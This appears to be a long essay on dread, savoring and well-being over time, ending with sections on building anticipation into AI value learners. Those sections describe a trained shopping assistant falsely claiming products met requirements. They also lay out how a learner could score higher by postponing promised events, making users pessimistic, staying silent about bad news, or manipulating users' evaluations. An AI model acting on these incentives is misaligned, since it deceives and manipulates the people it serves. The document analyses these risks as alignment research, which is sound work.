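The hardest objection is that a person may judge the same choice differently at different times. The extreme dreaders in the brain-scanning experiment accepted a stronger shock to shorten the wait. Suppose the shorter wait saved one of them 8 units of dread and the stronger shock added 5 units of pain. The choice reduces their total suffering by 3 units, but they make it while feeling the dread and only imagining the shock. A minute later, when the dread is over and they are feeling the shock, they might wish they had chosen differently.

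Brunnermeier and Parker point out that such conflicts can arise even when all of a person's beliefs are accurate. If memories lose their value as they fade, the person's ranking of the same events can change with time. Suppose someone can have 10 units of pleasure this year or 9 next year. This year, they discount next year's pleasure by 10 percent and prefer the early one, by 10 to 8.1. Next year, they give past pleasure half its original weight and prefer the late one, by 9 to 5. Averaging the two standpoints favors the late pleasure, by 8.55 to 7.5, but it gives them equal weight, which neither set of preferences requires.

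In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that how well off someone is at a moment depends on the perspective of that moment, and that values from different perspectives can't necessarily be added. If he is right, subtracting 5 units of pain from 8 units of dread may not give a meaningful answer. Yet people still have to choose a date for a painful event, and most of them accept some discomfort at one time to avoid more at another. A sensible precaution is to ask people who have been through the event whether they are glad they had it sooner. If they are, the perspectives before and after it agree, and we don't need a theory to reconcile them.

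### What should a doctor tell a patient?

Medical information raises several of these objections at once. A patient may feel hopeful because of a false belief, and correcting the belief would take away the hope but let the patient plan better.

In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) ask how much an expert should tell someone whose beliefs affect their well-being. They show that a utility function built in the usual way, from the person's choices, can't answer this question.

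In an invented example, two patients each think there is a 60 percent chance that they are healthy. Being sure of it would give the first patient 10 units of good feeling and the second 20. Their feelings rise in proportion to their confidence, so they now have 6 and 12 units. A test wouldn't change either patient's average feeling, because the possible good and bad news balance out. If they are ill, knowing it would let them make plans worth 8 units, so both choose the test.

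Suppose both results are bad. Telling the first patient takes away 6 units of hope and adds 8 units of better planning, a gain of 2. Telling the second takes away 12 and adds 8, a loss of 4. A doctor who wants to do the best for each patient from this point on would tell only the first, while a doctor who respects the choice they both made beforehand would tell both.

Withholding only bad news is also hard, because patients who know that their doctor always passes on good news will take silence as bad news. The policy protects them only if they misunderstand it, and it may make them distrust the doctor later. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) uses the same kind of model to design disclosure for a patient who avoids information. It works backward through two stages, finding the best thing to say at the later stage and then at the start.

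### The gain from believing something false

Brunnermeier and Parker explain why some optimism might make a person better off, even after allowing for the mistakes it causes. A small increase in optimism adds to the pleasure of anticipation right away. The small error it causes does little harm if the person was already near the best decision, because that is the point at which small changes stop bringing improvement.

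Suppose that overestimating the chance of a good outcome by *b* percentage points adds 0.4*b* units of pleasure and causes worse decisions that cost 0.02*b*² units. The net gain is

$$0.4b-0.02b^2$$

With an error of 1 point, the person gains 0.4 units of pleasure and loses only 0.02. The net gain is largest at 10 points, where the person gains 4 units and loses 2. At 20 points the gain and the loss are equal, and any further optimism leaves the person worse off than having no error.

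In the paper's investment example, people with the best beliefs in this sense may buy an asset that loses money on average but has a small chance of a very large return, because buying it lets them dream about winning. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people can't believe in something impossible, so someone has to buy a lottery ticket before they can look forward to the prize.

The paper's framework also implies that accurate beliefs are always best for the believer if well-being leaves out anticipation and memory. But anyone who counts savoring in full has to accept that a false belief can sometimes be good for the believer. Some people will see this as a reason to count savoring less. Others may respond that people care about knowing the truth as well as about feeling good, and that a measure of well-being should include both.

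The theory describes an ideal balance, and real people may be far from it. Brunnermeier and Parker think of the process as subconscious, so people don't know that their beliefs are biased. People can't check whether their optimism does more good than harm without learning the true probability, which would end the optimism.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that affects movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. A blood test can show for certain whether someone has inherited the gene, but the disease has no cure.

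Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not been tested when they joined. Over ten years, about 7 percent of those whose status was uncertain chose to take the test, and about 5 percent did so before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was only 200 to 300 dollars, though seeing a neurologist and a counselor could double the cost.

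Money doesn't seem to explain the low rate. When people gave their reasons for not testing, 60 percent said they preferred living with uncertainty, 20 percent said the financial cost was important, and 8 percent said the time was. Testing before symptoms was only slightly more common in Canada than in the United States, although Canadians had less reason to worry about losing their insurance.

Many people who did not take the test were far too optimistic. Doctors examined them regularly without telling them the results. Patients whose signs made the doctors at least 99 percent confident of the disease put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance of carrying it. The disease can impair thinking, but Oster and colleagues found the same optimism in people with much milder signs.

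People who were uncertain whether they carried the gene also lived as if they were healthy. Those who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. Uncertain people retired at about the same rate as people without the gene, though those with the most symptoms showed some sign of retiring earlier. If uncertain people had planned for both possibilities, their retirement rate would have been between those of the other two groups.

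Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Being healthy with the right plans is worth 1, and being ill with the right plans is worth 0. Someone who is ill but has planned for good health loses a further *m*. Anticipating a healthy life with the right plans adds *h*. If *p* is the real chance of carrying the gene, an untested person who believes they are healthy gets

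$$h+(1-p)-pm$$

and a person who pays a cost *C* for the test gets

$$h(1-p)+(1-p)-C$$

The test is therefore worth

$$p(m-h)-C$$

Genetic testing improves people's plans but takes away hope, and both effects matter only if the person carries the gene. The formula applies up to the level of risk at which untested people start to plan for illness.

Suppose *m* is 0.4, *h* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.06, and the loss from planning for illness when healthy is also 0.4. At a risk of 50 percent, the test is worth 0.05 − 0.06, or −0.01, so the person refuses it. At 75 percent, it is worth 0.075 − 0.06, or 0.015, so they accept. This fits the finding that people became more likely to take the test as their signs got worse. If *h* were as large as *m*, the test would not be worthwhile at any level of risk.

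The model also explains why some people took the test after their symptoms had already convinced them they had the disease. In another group, 75 percent of people who noticed symptoms while still untested later took the test. By then they had no hope to lose, and proof could help with, for example, a disability claim.

A model without anticipation can't explain the optimistic beliefs. It can explain why people at 90 percent risk behave as if they were healthy only if planning for illness when healthy is at least nine times as bad as planning for health when ill. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and the answers were evenly divided. The survey didn't measure how strongly people preferred one mistake to the other, so it is only weak evidence against such an assumption.

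Oster and colleagues conclude that avoiding the test is best for the people who avoid it, and that no one should reveal their status to them by accident. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that people avoid the news, believe what they would like to believe and plan accordingly. Oster and colleagues infer the benefit of hope from this behavior, without a diary showing that untested people felt better than they would have after a test. Even if they did, the researchers assume in their model that the amount of optimism people have is the best amount. Someone who leaves it too late to travel or arrange care may have lost much more than their hope was worth.

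The refusal still deserves respect. These people knew about the disease in their family, knew there was a test and mostly gave a reason that made sense. Respecting their refusal doesn't mean confirming a false belief if they ask a direct question. Respecting it is harder to defend when the information would affect someone else, such as a partner deciding whether to have children. Oster and colleagues make a similar exception for contagious diseases, where more testing may benefit society even if a person would rather not know.

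### Two lives with the same moments

Some people want their lives to improve over time even if the order of events makes no difference to how they feel, and philosophers have debated whether they are right to want this.

Velleman imagines two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then leads through years of struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a happy childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. Every moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other. Velleman thinks that most people would consider the improving life better. If so, the value of a life is more than the sum of the well-being in its moments.

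He adds that if well-being were a simple sum, an unhappy childhood would permanently lower the best total a person could reach. But people who read about such a childhood in a biography don't conclude that the subject's life as a whole can no longer be as good as it could have been.

Velleman thinks the way events fit together in a person's story matters, not that later happiness counts for more. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and suspects the politician would be indifferent. The politician would care much more if he knew that the early success would begin a decline and the late success would end a long struggle. Winning an election after years of work gives the work a point, while winning the lottery might make the politician just as happy but would make the work unnecessary.

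Velleman's marriage example compares two lives that are equally pleasant from day to day, so the timing of happiness is the same in both. In one, ten unhappy years end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, ten equally unhappy years lead to happiness with the original partner. Velleman prefers the second life because the early difficulties contributed to the later happiness.

This argument gives little support to most of the improving sequences that researchers have studied. Eating a Greek dinner first doesn't make a French dinner an achievement, and a massage isn't earned by having a headache beforehand. The argument applies better to wages that rise to reward growing skill, and less well to raises that follow a fixed schedule.

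### Do feelings or achievements explain the intuition?

One reply is that readers can't imagine the two lives as equal. People usually have more to hope for when their lives are improving and more to regret when their lives are in decline, and readers may count these feelings even when asked to ignore them. The philosopher Dale Dorsey tries to rule this out in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015). He compares the football star O. J. Simpson, who ended up in prison, with an invented woman who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Dorsey asks readers to suppose that Simpson is not at all upset about having once been better off. He thinks the coach's life still has something good that Simpson's lacks.

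Not everyone will share that judgment. Richard Kraut (2018), in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the story of a life should count only when it affects the person's experience, and that no period of life matters less than another. On this view, if two sequences produce equal feelings, there is no difference in their value left to explain.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to keep both the intuition that order matters and the view that a life's well-being is the sum of its moments. They divide well-being at each moment into what is good at that moment alone, what is good in light of the past and what is good in light of what the person expects or could expect. A Nobel Prize after years of research is worth more than its recipient's pleasure on the day, because of the work behind it. Once the sum includes these values, changing the order of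 events in a life changes the total, so the two lives in Velleman's example would not be equal.

Dorsey quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has well-being of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in five successive periods, and another has the same numbers in reverse. Both add up to 250. Velleman would say the first life can still be better. Hersch and Weltman would say that if it is better, at least one of the numbers is wrong. For someone choosing between the two lives, it may not matter whether the extra value belongs to the moments or to the whole.

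Hersch and Weltman's disagreement with Dorsey matters more in practice. Dorsey thinks later success can make earlier work more valuable at the time the person did it. Hersch and Weltman count only the success the person could expect, just as an investor's decision can be good even if the investment fails through bad luck. On their view, a scientist who dies a week before an unexpected breakthrough misses the breakthrough, but the years of work don't become worse.

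Dorsey's own explanation is that an upward slope is usually a sign that a person has achieved a long-term goal. To test this, he compares two weekends. In one, a person has a great Friday evening, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. In the other, the person starts with the hangover on Friday, feels slightly better on Saturday and has a great time on Sunday. If improvement were good in itself, the second weekend should be better, but Dorsey thinks the order makes very little difference.

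The philosopher Joshua Glasgow, who believes loss is bad in itself, accepts that the improving weekend is better. Many of the museum visitors who rated orders of five weekends would probably agree with him. But they were choosing weekends in advance, when they could look forward to a good ending. Dorsey asks how good the weekend is apart from that pleasure. The two results are compatible if people like improving weekends mostly for the anticipation.

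Dorsey also considers whether an improving life is better for people who want one. He rejects this as a full explanation, because the coach's life seems better even if she never thought about its overall shape. But such a desire may be enough to justify the order of a person's dinners. Someone who knows that both orders will feel the same and still wants the best dinner last has a reason to have it last, though probably not to give up much for it.

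### Does it matter when a pain happens?

Many philosophers have held that a rational person gives equal weight to all parts of their life. Dorsey quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." John Rawls defended a similar principle. An hour of toothache hurts as much in June as in May, so the date alone seems a poor reason to care about it less.

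Derek Parfit (1984) challenged this principle in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined waking up in a hospital where patients have to be awake and in pain during surgery, then take a drug that makes them forget it. His nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope to be the patient whose operation is over, although that patient's life contains nine more hours of pain.

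If reason requires equal concern for all times, this hope is irrational. Parfit found the hope hard to condemn and used it to question whether reason does require this. He also noticed that the difference between past and future matters less when the pain is someone else's. People who learn that their mother suffered for months before she died feel little relief that the suffering is over. Relief about one's own past pain may therefore reflect one's position in time more than how bad the pain was.

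In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Tom Dougherty (2011) argues that ignoring past pain can lead a cautious person to accept more pain for no benefit. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or none on Tuesday and three on Thursday.

On Monday, the patient most fears the first schedule, which totals five hours of pain. She accepts an offer that takes 29 minutes off Thursday's surgery if she is on the first schedule, but adds 30 minutes if she is on the second. By Wednesday, a drug has made her forget what happened on Tuesday. If she cares only about pain still to come, the second schedule is now worse, because it has three and a half hours left and the first has only 31 minutes. She therefore accepts an offer that takes 29 minutes off the second schedule and adds 30 to the first. Whichever schedule she is on, she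 ends up with one extra minute of pain. If she had counted Tuesday's pain on Wednesday, she would have refused the second offer.

The argument shows that this pattern of concern can leave someone worse off, even if she sees the second offer coming. If she refused the first offer, she would still accept the second on Wednesday, and her total pain would last either five and a half hours or two hours and 31 minutes. If she accepted both, it would last either five hours and one minute or three hours and one minute, which a cautious person would prefer on Monday. But the argument depends on her dislike of risk, so it doesn't show that every preference for past pain is irrational.

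None of these arguments makes it irrational to hurry to the dentist because of dread. A person can care equally about every day of their life and still choose the earlier date, because the later one brings extra days of fear. The same is true of someone who delays a pleasure to savor it. The discounted utility model conflicts with equal concern if its positive discount rate represents a lower concern for later feelings. By Sidgwick's standard, a person who follows the model then makes a mistake that a person moved only by dread avoids.

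Caring more about the future than the past does not add a separate reason to get pain over with. A painful appointment on the first day of a 30-day month is in the past for the other 29 days, while one on the last day lies ahead all month. Someone who cares more about the future will therefore judge their life better on most days if pains come first and pleasures last. But adding up those daily judgments counts the same pain 30 times, unless the person also feels better on those days. If they do, the benefit is relief from dread, which the original case for getting pain over with already includes.

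### Sorting the preferences

These are preferences to respect:

- Bringing a pain forward to avoid dread that the person would really feel, if the cost is less than the dread avoided and no cheaper treatment would help as much.
- Delaying a pleasure that the person enjoys looking forward to, as long as they eventually have it.
- Refusing medical information, if the person understands what they are refusing and nobody else needs the result.
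- Arranging work so that early effort leads to later success, if the person values the achievement.
- Keeping the best until last simply because the person likes that order, when it costs little or nothing.

These are preferences to correct by informing the person, who may then choose again:

- Hurrying an operation because of a false belief about how much it will hurt.
- Paying to shorten a wait that will feel much better than the person expects, or accepting a long wait that will feel much worse.
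- Choosing an order for a contrast that the person won't feel.
- Repeating the more painful of two experiences because a gentler ending made it seem less painful overall.
- Postponing a pleasure again and again in the belief that the next date will be the last.

These are cases on which the theories disagree:

- A hopeful false belief that makes someone happier but leads to worse plans. A theory that counts only feelings may favor leaving it alone, while a theory that values knowledge favors correcting it.
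- Giving up a substantial amount of pleasure for an improving life that feels no better. Velleman could approve if the improvement reflects an achievement, but Kraut's view gives no reason to do it.
- Accepting a stronger pain to shorten the dread, then regretting it during the pain. Adding up the feelings gives one answer, but Velleman doubts that feelings from different times can always be added.
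- Preferring ten hours of past pain to one hour of future pain. Sidgwick's principle condemns the preference, and Parfit doubted that reason requires people to give it up.

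## Building anticipation into a value learner

### Why adding up scores leaves out the wait

Systems that learn what people want usually start from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a score (the reward) for taking an action in a state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that use this framework to infer people's rewards from their choices. The largest published application they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

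Routes suit the method because a hilly road is about equally tiresome whether or not the driver has been thinking about it all week. Appointments are different. *CRED* (2026), a recent method for learning from people's comparisons, defines the value of a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) as

$$R(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)$$

where *ξ* (xi) is the trajectory, *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*, and *H* is the last step. The discount factor *γ* (gamma) is 1/(1 + *ρ*) in the notation of the discounted utility model, so this is Samuelson's sum again, with separability built in.

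Suppose a patient spends a month at home except for one day in the hospital for a painful procedure. Each day at home scores 0 and the procedure scores −100. If the procedure is *T* days away, the month is worth −100*γ*ᵀ. With *γ* at or below 1, an earlier date is never better. No score for "at home" can change this, because the learner has to score a day at home the same whether the procedure is tomorrow or nothing is planned, and dread is the difference between those two days.

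As with the deferred holidays, a learner that sees the patient ask for the earliest date can infer a negative discount rate, or a *γ* above 1. But Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known. A learner built that way can explain the request only as random error or a liking for the procedure, and an assistant that inferred a liking would look for more procedures to book.

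### Adding expectations and memories to the state

The repair is to put the missing facts into the state. Let *e*ₜ stand for what the person expects at time *t* and *m*ₜ for what they remember. In a simple version, the score for a day becomes

$$r(s_t,e_t,m_t)=u(s_t)+a(e_t)+g(m_t)$$

where *u* is the utility of what happens that day, *a* is anticipatory utility and *g* is memory utility. The patient's state five days into a 20-day wait is now "at home, expecting the procedure in 15 days, no memory of it yet." The expectation counts down each day and jumps when news arrives. The memory appears after the procedure and then fades. If *a* is −2 on every day of waiting, a procedure in 20 days costs 100 + 40, or 140, with no change to the discount factor. The learner still adds up scores, so the usual methods still work.

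The state has to include the patient's beliefs about upcoming appointments, not just the appointment calendar, because a patient can dread an appointment that the clinic has already canceled and feel nothing about one that nobody has mentioned. It also has to include a probability, since in the model that best fit the experiments by Iigaya and colleagues, people felt a mixture of savoring and dread when they didn't know whether a reward was coming.

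The mathematics for this already exists. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention in a footnote that encoding the whole history in the state can handle dependence on the past. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with rewards that depend on all past observations and actions. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) splits the information added to the state into a belief state and a taste state. This is useful here because it separates a person's expectations, which change when they hear about an Italian dinner tomorrow, from what they feel like eating, which changes if they had one yesterday.

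A supplement to *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents. Human-Sensor and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) works through a traveler's choice between a familiar place to stay and a new one. The traveler's psychological state consists of the probabilities they give to each outcome, and the pleasure of anticipation increases with certainty. The traveler can pay a full, non-refundable deposit on the familiar place and still go to the new one if the state at the second step is past a threshold, and an assistant that took the deposit as the traveler's final preference would be wrong in that case.

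The main practical difficulty is the number of possible histories. If ten different things can happen each day, a month has 10³⁰ possible histories, so a designer has to choose a way to summarize them. For one medical procedure, combining 100 physical states with 31 possible waiting times (including none) and five strengths of memory would give 15,500 states, which is easy to handle. But the summary also limits which feelings the learner can represent. If it records only the number of days left, the learner can't distinguish a patient who thinks about the procedure all day from one who has forgotten it.

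### An illustration: a procedure in 20 days

In an invented example, a clinic can perform a procedure 20 days from now, causing 100 units of pain, or today with a weaker anesthetic, causing 120. The patient chooses today. Three models explain the choice.

In the discounting model, pain 20 days away must count at least 1.2 times as much as pain today, so the weight on pain must grow by at least 0.92 percent with each day of delay. At that rate, 100 units of pain a year from now would count as much as almost 2,800 units today.

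In the dread model, all days have equal weight, but each day of waiting adds 2 units of dread. The total for waiting is 140 units, so the patient is better off accepting 120. The patient would make the same choice with any dread above 1 unit a day.

In the misprediction model, the patient expects dread of 2 units a day, but a diary from earlier waits shows an average of 0.5. The total disutility of waiting would actually be 110 units, so choosing today is a mistake that leaves the patient 10 units worse off.

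The models give different answers if the patient would learn of the procedure only on the day, as when a parent chooses for a child or an adult leaves instructions for future cases. The discounting model's answer stays the same, because it weights pain only by date. In the other two models, there is nothing to dread until that day, so the later procedure has a disutility of 100.

| | Discounting model | Dread model | Misprediction model |
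|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, if the patient knows | At least 120 | 140 | 110 (patient expects 140) |
| Better date, if the patient knows | Today | Today | In 20 days |
| Cost of waiting, if the patient learns on the day | At least 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Better date, if the patient learns on the day | Today | In 20 days | In 20 days |
| Wait at which the two options are equally bad, if the patient knows | 20 days at most | 10 days | 40 days |

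An assistant that adopted the discounting model would bring forward every pain, even those the patient had never heard of. It would also put off pleasures, since a massage worth 10 today would count for at least 12 if it came in 20 days. The patient's choice doesn't support this behavior.

Under the dread model, the assistant should book today's procedure unless it can cut the dread by more than half. Under the misprediction model, it should show the patient the mood diary and let them choose again. If they still choose today, the assistant should book it, because a mood diary can miss other burdens of waiting, such as distraction.

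The patient's decision fits all three models. Asking them to schedule a surprise for a friend, as in the earlier test, would help distinguish the discounting model from the other two, but no choice they make can distinguish dread from a mistaken forecast of it.

### What choices can't settle

This is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns it into behavior and contains all their biases. They show that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so that further observation would add nothing, any reward function fits the behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

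The patient might want nothing and act from fixed habit, want at each moment exactly what they do, or want the opposite of everything they do and choose wrongly every time. When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because these absurd pairs of wants and planner are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases is longer. And for any realistic account, there is another of about the same length with the wants reversed and the planner reversed to match. Part of their argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the computer language used to write it.

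Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions," which no observation can supply. Using the diary in the procedure case requires assuming that the entry measures feeling and that the feeling counts. Writing "0.5" is also behavior, and an observer could read it as bravado. The assumption is reasonable, and most people make it about each other every day. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions.

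In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave a learner a short list of possible human failings: false beliefs, random error, and hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards. The learner then inferred preferences and failings together. In one example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and eats there. The learner concluded that she either made a very random choice or preferred the café and gave in to temptation. When another agent chose the donut store twice and the café once, the learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A learner whose model left out time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues also showed similar routes to 120 people, who rated temptation highest among the explanations.

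Their list doesn't include dread or savoring, and hyperbolic discounting makes people put pains off instead of bringing them forward. A designer could add both feelings, along with a false belief about how strong they will be, but choices alone still wouldn't distinguish some explanations. Suppose a learner starts out 70 percent confident in the dread model and 30 percent in the misprediction model. If both predict the same choices, the learner will still be at 70 and 30 after a thousand choices. Diary entries that were ten times as likely under the misprediction model as under the dread model would move it to 19 and 81.

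In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when people's discount rate changes with delay, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about their rewards to identify the best policy. This matters for dread because, in Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, someone with a constant discount rate and a constant disutility from dread appears to have a discount rate that changes with delay.

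According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), comparisons alone also can't separate how much people value an option from how much attention they pay and which option they pick by default. Suppose a patient picks the early slot, which is listed first, 73 percent of the time. On the log-odds scale such models use, that is a net pull of about 1 toward the early slot. The patient may value the early slot by 1 unit more, or may value the later slot by 1 unit more but have a pull of 2 toward whatever is listed first. More choices from the same list won't show which explanation is right.

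*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that some methods work in certain settings and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Where dread is involved, it would be risky for a value learner to give a patient's tenth booking more weight than their first, because people seldom compare how a wait felt with how they had expected it to feel.

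Intervening can sometimes reveal a bias that observation alone can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose visits to a certain dentist go well 40 percent of the time, and the user remembers half of the bad visits as good. The user then acts exactly like an unbiased person whose visits go well 70 percent of the time, so watching can't tell the two apart. If the bias is a confirmation bias, which gets stronger as the user becomes more confident, an observer can expose it by forcing a run of failures, after which an unbiased user gives up on the option but a biased one keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every fixed bias, and the proof assumes that users update their beliefs by a precise rule.

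With the patient's agreement, the assistant could study dread by varying how far ahead it announces minor appointments and comparing the patient's diary entries. Nobody should arrange a run of bad dental visits to find out whether a patient is biased, and this gentler intervention is better suited to dread.

### Learning from whole sequences

Asking people about whole sequences doesn't avoid the trouble with separability if the model fitted to their answers still adds up steps. Much recent work asks about whole sequences but often fits such a model. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare whole clips of movement and give reasons for their preference. The reward model then predicts a score for each step and combines them. The paper acknowledges that comparisons of clips don't determine the scores of the steps.

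Such a model goes wrong when it compares two sequences. In one, the patient hears about the procedure today and has it in 20 days. In the other, the procedure is on the same day, but the patient hears about it only that morning. The two are physically almost identical, so a model that scores only physical states must treat them as practically equal, even if everyone who compares them prefers the second. It couldn't learn this preference from a million comparisons, while a model with expectations in its state could learn it from a few.

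*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to this. It calculates a trajectory's features from a running belief about a state that can't be observed directly. That belief is about the actual state and isn't a record of what a patient fears, but the same kind of calculation could be used for both.

Other researchers give the learner a small memory. A reward machine is a short list of memory states with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the memory state as well as on what happens. For a holiday, the states "nothing booked," "booked" and "been" might be enough. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) chooses questions that could each rule out half of the remaining machines, so at best ten questions would reduce about a thousand candidates to one. *RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent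 goals from comparisons of trajectory segments and proves that, under certain assumptions, the resulting behavior is close to the best possible. Its comparisons come from an automaton, a formal description of the task, rather than from people. These results show that a system can learn such goals from consistent answers, but people's answers about sequences change with the question, and nobody can write down a patient's dread in advance as an automaton.

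Whole-sequence ratings also include errors of memory. A value learner trained on the responses of most students in the cold-water experiment would have learned to add 30 seconds of pain. The learner may also introduce an error of its own. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports that some deep reinforcement learning systems give too much weight to the peaks of an episode, and that the choice of training algorithm can prevent this. The paper also presents the peak-end rule as a property of any system that spreads credit over time in a similar way. Results from artificial networks are weak support for such a broad claim, which also fits poorly with the studies in which people's average feeling best predicted their memories. The practical risk remains that a system could overweight a peak even if every rating it received were accurate.

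### Feedback after the event

Asking people after they know the outcome avoids a different problem. Many chatbots learn from ratings that users or evaluators give at the end of a conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that this rewards a system for raising expectations. They trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customer. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real utility fell. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

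Their remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and ask for the rating then. They compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people, who rated the assistant on a five-point scale before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
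| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people with regrets | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally pleasant to deal with, so a designer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer either. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, but the differences in other rows are large.

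For anticipation, though, the remedy removes too much. Liang and colleagues define utility by what happens in the world and what the person does, so what the person believes after the conversation counts only if it changes their actions. The system therefore gets no credit for false hope, but it also gets none for two months of looking forward to a real holiday. A learner meant to respect savoring needs hindsight ratings of the event and separate reports from the wait, and it should not substitute either for the other.

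### Promising, postponing and keeping quiet

A learner that counts what people feel while they wait has an incentive to influence what they expect. Suppose a holiday is worth 60 units to a user, who also gets 2 units a day from looking forward to it. An assistant that promises the holiday and delivers it after 30 days scores 60 + 60, or 120. If it kept postponing for a year and the user kept believing it, it would score 730 without ever booking the holiday. A real user would become suspicious, but even if the first postponement halved the pleasure of waiting, postponing once by 30 days and then delivering would score 60 + 60 + 30, or 150.

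In Loewenstein's model, people repeatedly postpone their own pleasures, but they can stop whenever they notice. An assistant that controls the booking can give them a new and convincing reason for each delay.

An assistant using the formula of Iigaya and colleagues could also raise its score by making users pessimistic before telling them good news, because the formula adds more savoring when the news is more surprising. In the earlier example, good news raised savoring from 4 units to 6 for someone who had expected a 50 percent chance of it. For someone who had expected a 10 percent chance, it would raise savoring to 7.6.

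Dread gives the learner an incentive to say nothing. In the dread model of the procedure, the total disutility is 120 for going today and 140 for waiting, but only 100 for booking the later date without telling the person. The more accurately the learner represents dread, the more clearly silence ranks as the best choice. This incentive may be stronger than the incentive to promise, because Dawson and Johnson found that expecting to be worse off affects people much more than expecting to be better off.

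Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyze the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their framework includes the person's "cognitive state," meaning anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as beliefs and emotions. They stress that including it doesn't settle *which* of a person's evaluations should count. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it converts him, and he then rates each later one +100. After *n* theories the total is 100(*n* − 2), so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

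Judging everything by the person's initial view removes that incentive but can trap them in that view. If Bob starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one. Likewise, if a patient books while terrified, the system would apply their priorities at that moment to their whole treatment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system would do nothing in many settings.

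Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. This definition might help, but applying it requires first separating people's reward function from their errors, which can't be done from behavior alone.

### Constraints and their costs

A designer could withhold credit for savoring until the promised event takes place on the promised date. The assistant would then gain nothing by postponing it, but would undervalue real pleasure whenever plans are uncertain. Suppose the same holiday has a 25 percent chance of cancellation. If we ignore disappointment, the user can expect 60 units of savoring and 45 from the holiday, a total of 105. The assistant would count only three quarters of the full 120, or 90, and would choose a duller but certain trip worth 95.

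For bad news, the assistant needs a rule that it can't break to raise its score. It should tell users about every appointment when it makes it, unless they have asked for something else. Compared with silence, this leaves the patient 40 units worse off in the dread model and 10 in the misprediction model. The exception avoids most of that loss. A patient who has asked to hear about procedures two days ahead suffers only 4 units of dread, which brings the total disutility of the later date to 104, better than going today. Two days may be too little time to arrange leave or tell the family, so the instruction should come from the patient and be easy to change.

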